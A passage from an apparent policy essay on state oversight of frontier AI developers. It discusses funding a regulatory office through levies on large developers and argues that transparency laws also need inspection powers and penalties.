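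One way to pay for the staff is to divide the office's full running costs among the large developers it oversees, as New York's law does. The office's budget then doesn't depend on how many violations it finds.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the states' present approach on different grounds, arguing that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason to keep a list of technical checks out of a statute, but a weaker argument against inspection, since a law could set the inspection power, the lottery and the penalties, and let the regulator update what inspectors look for. Without inspections, a state may discover that a report is false only if a whistleblower comes forward or something goes wrong.
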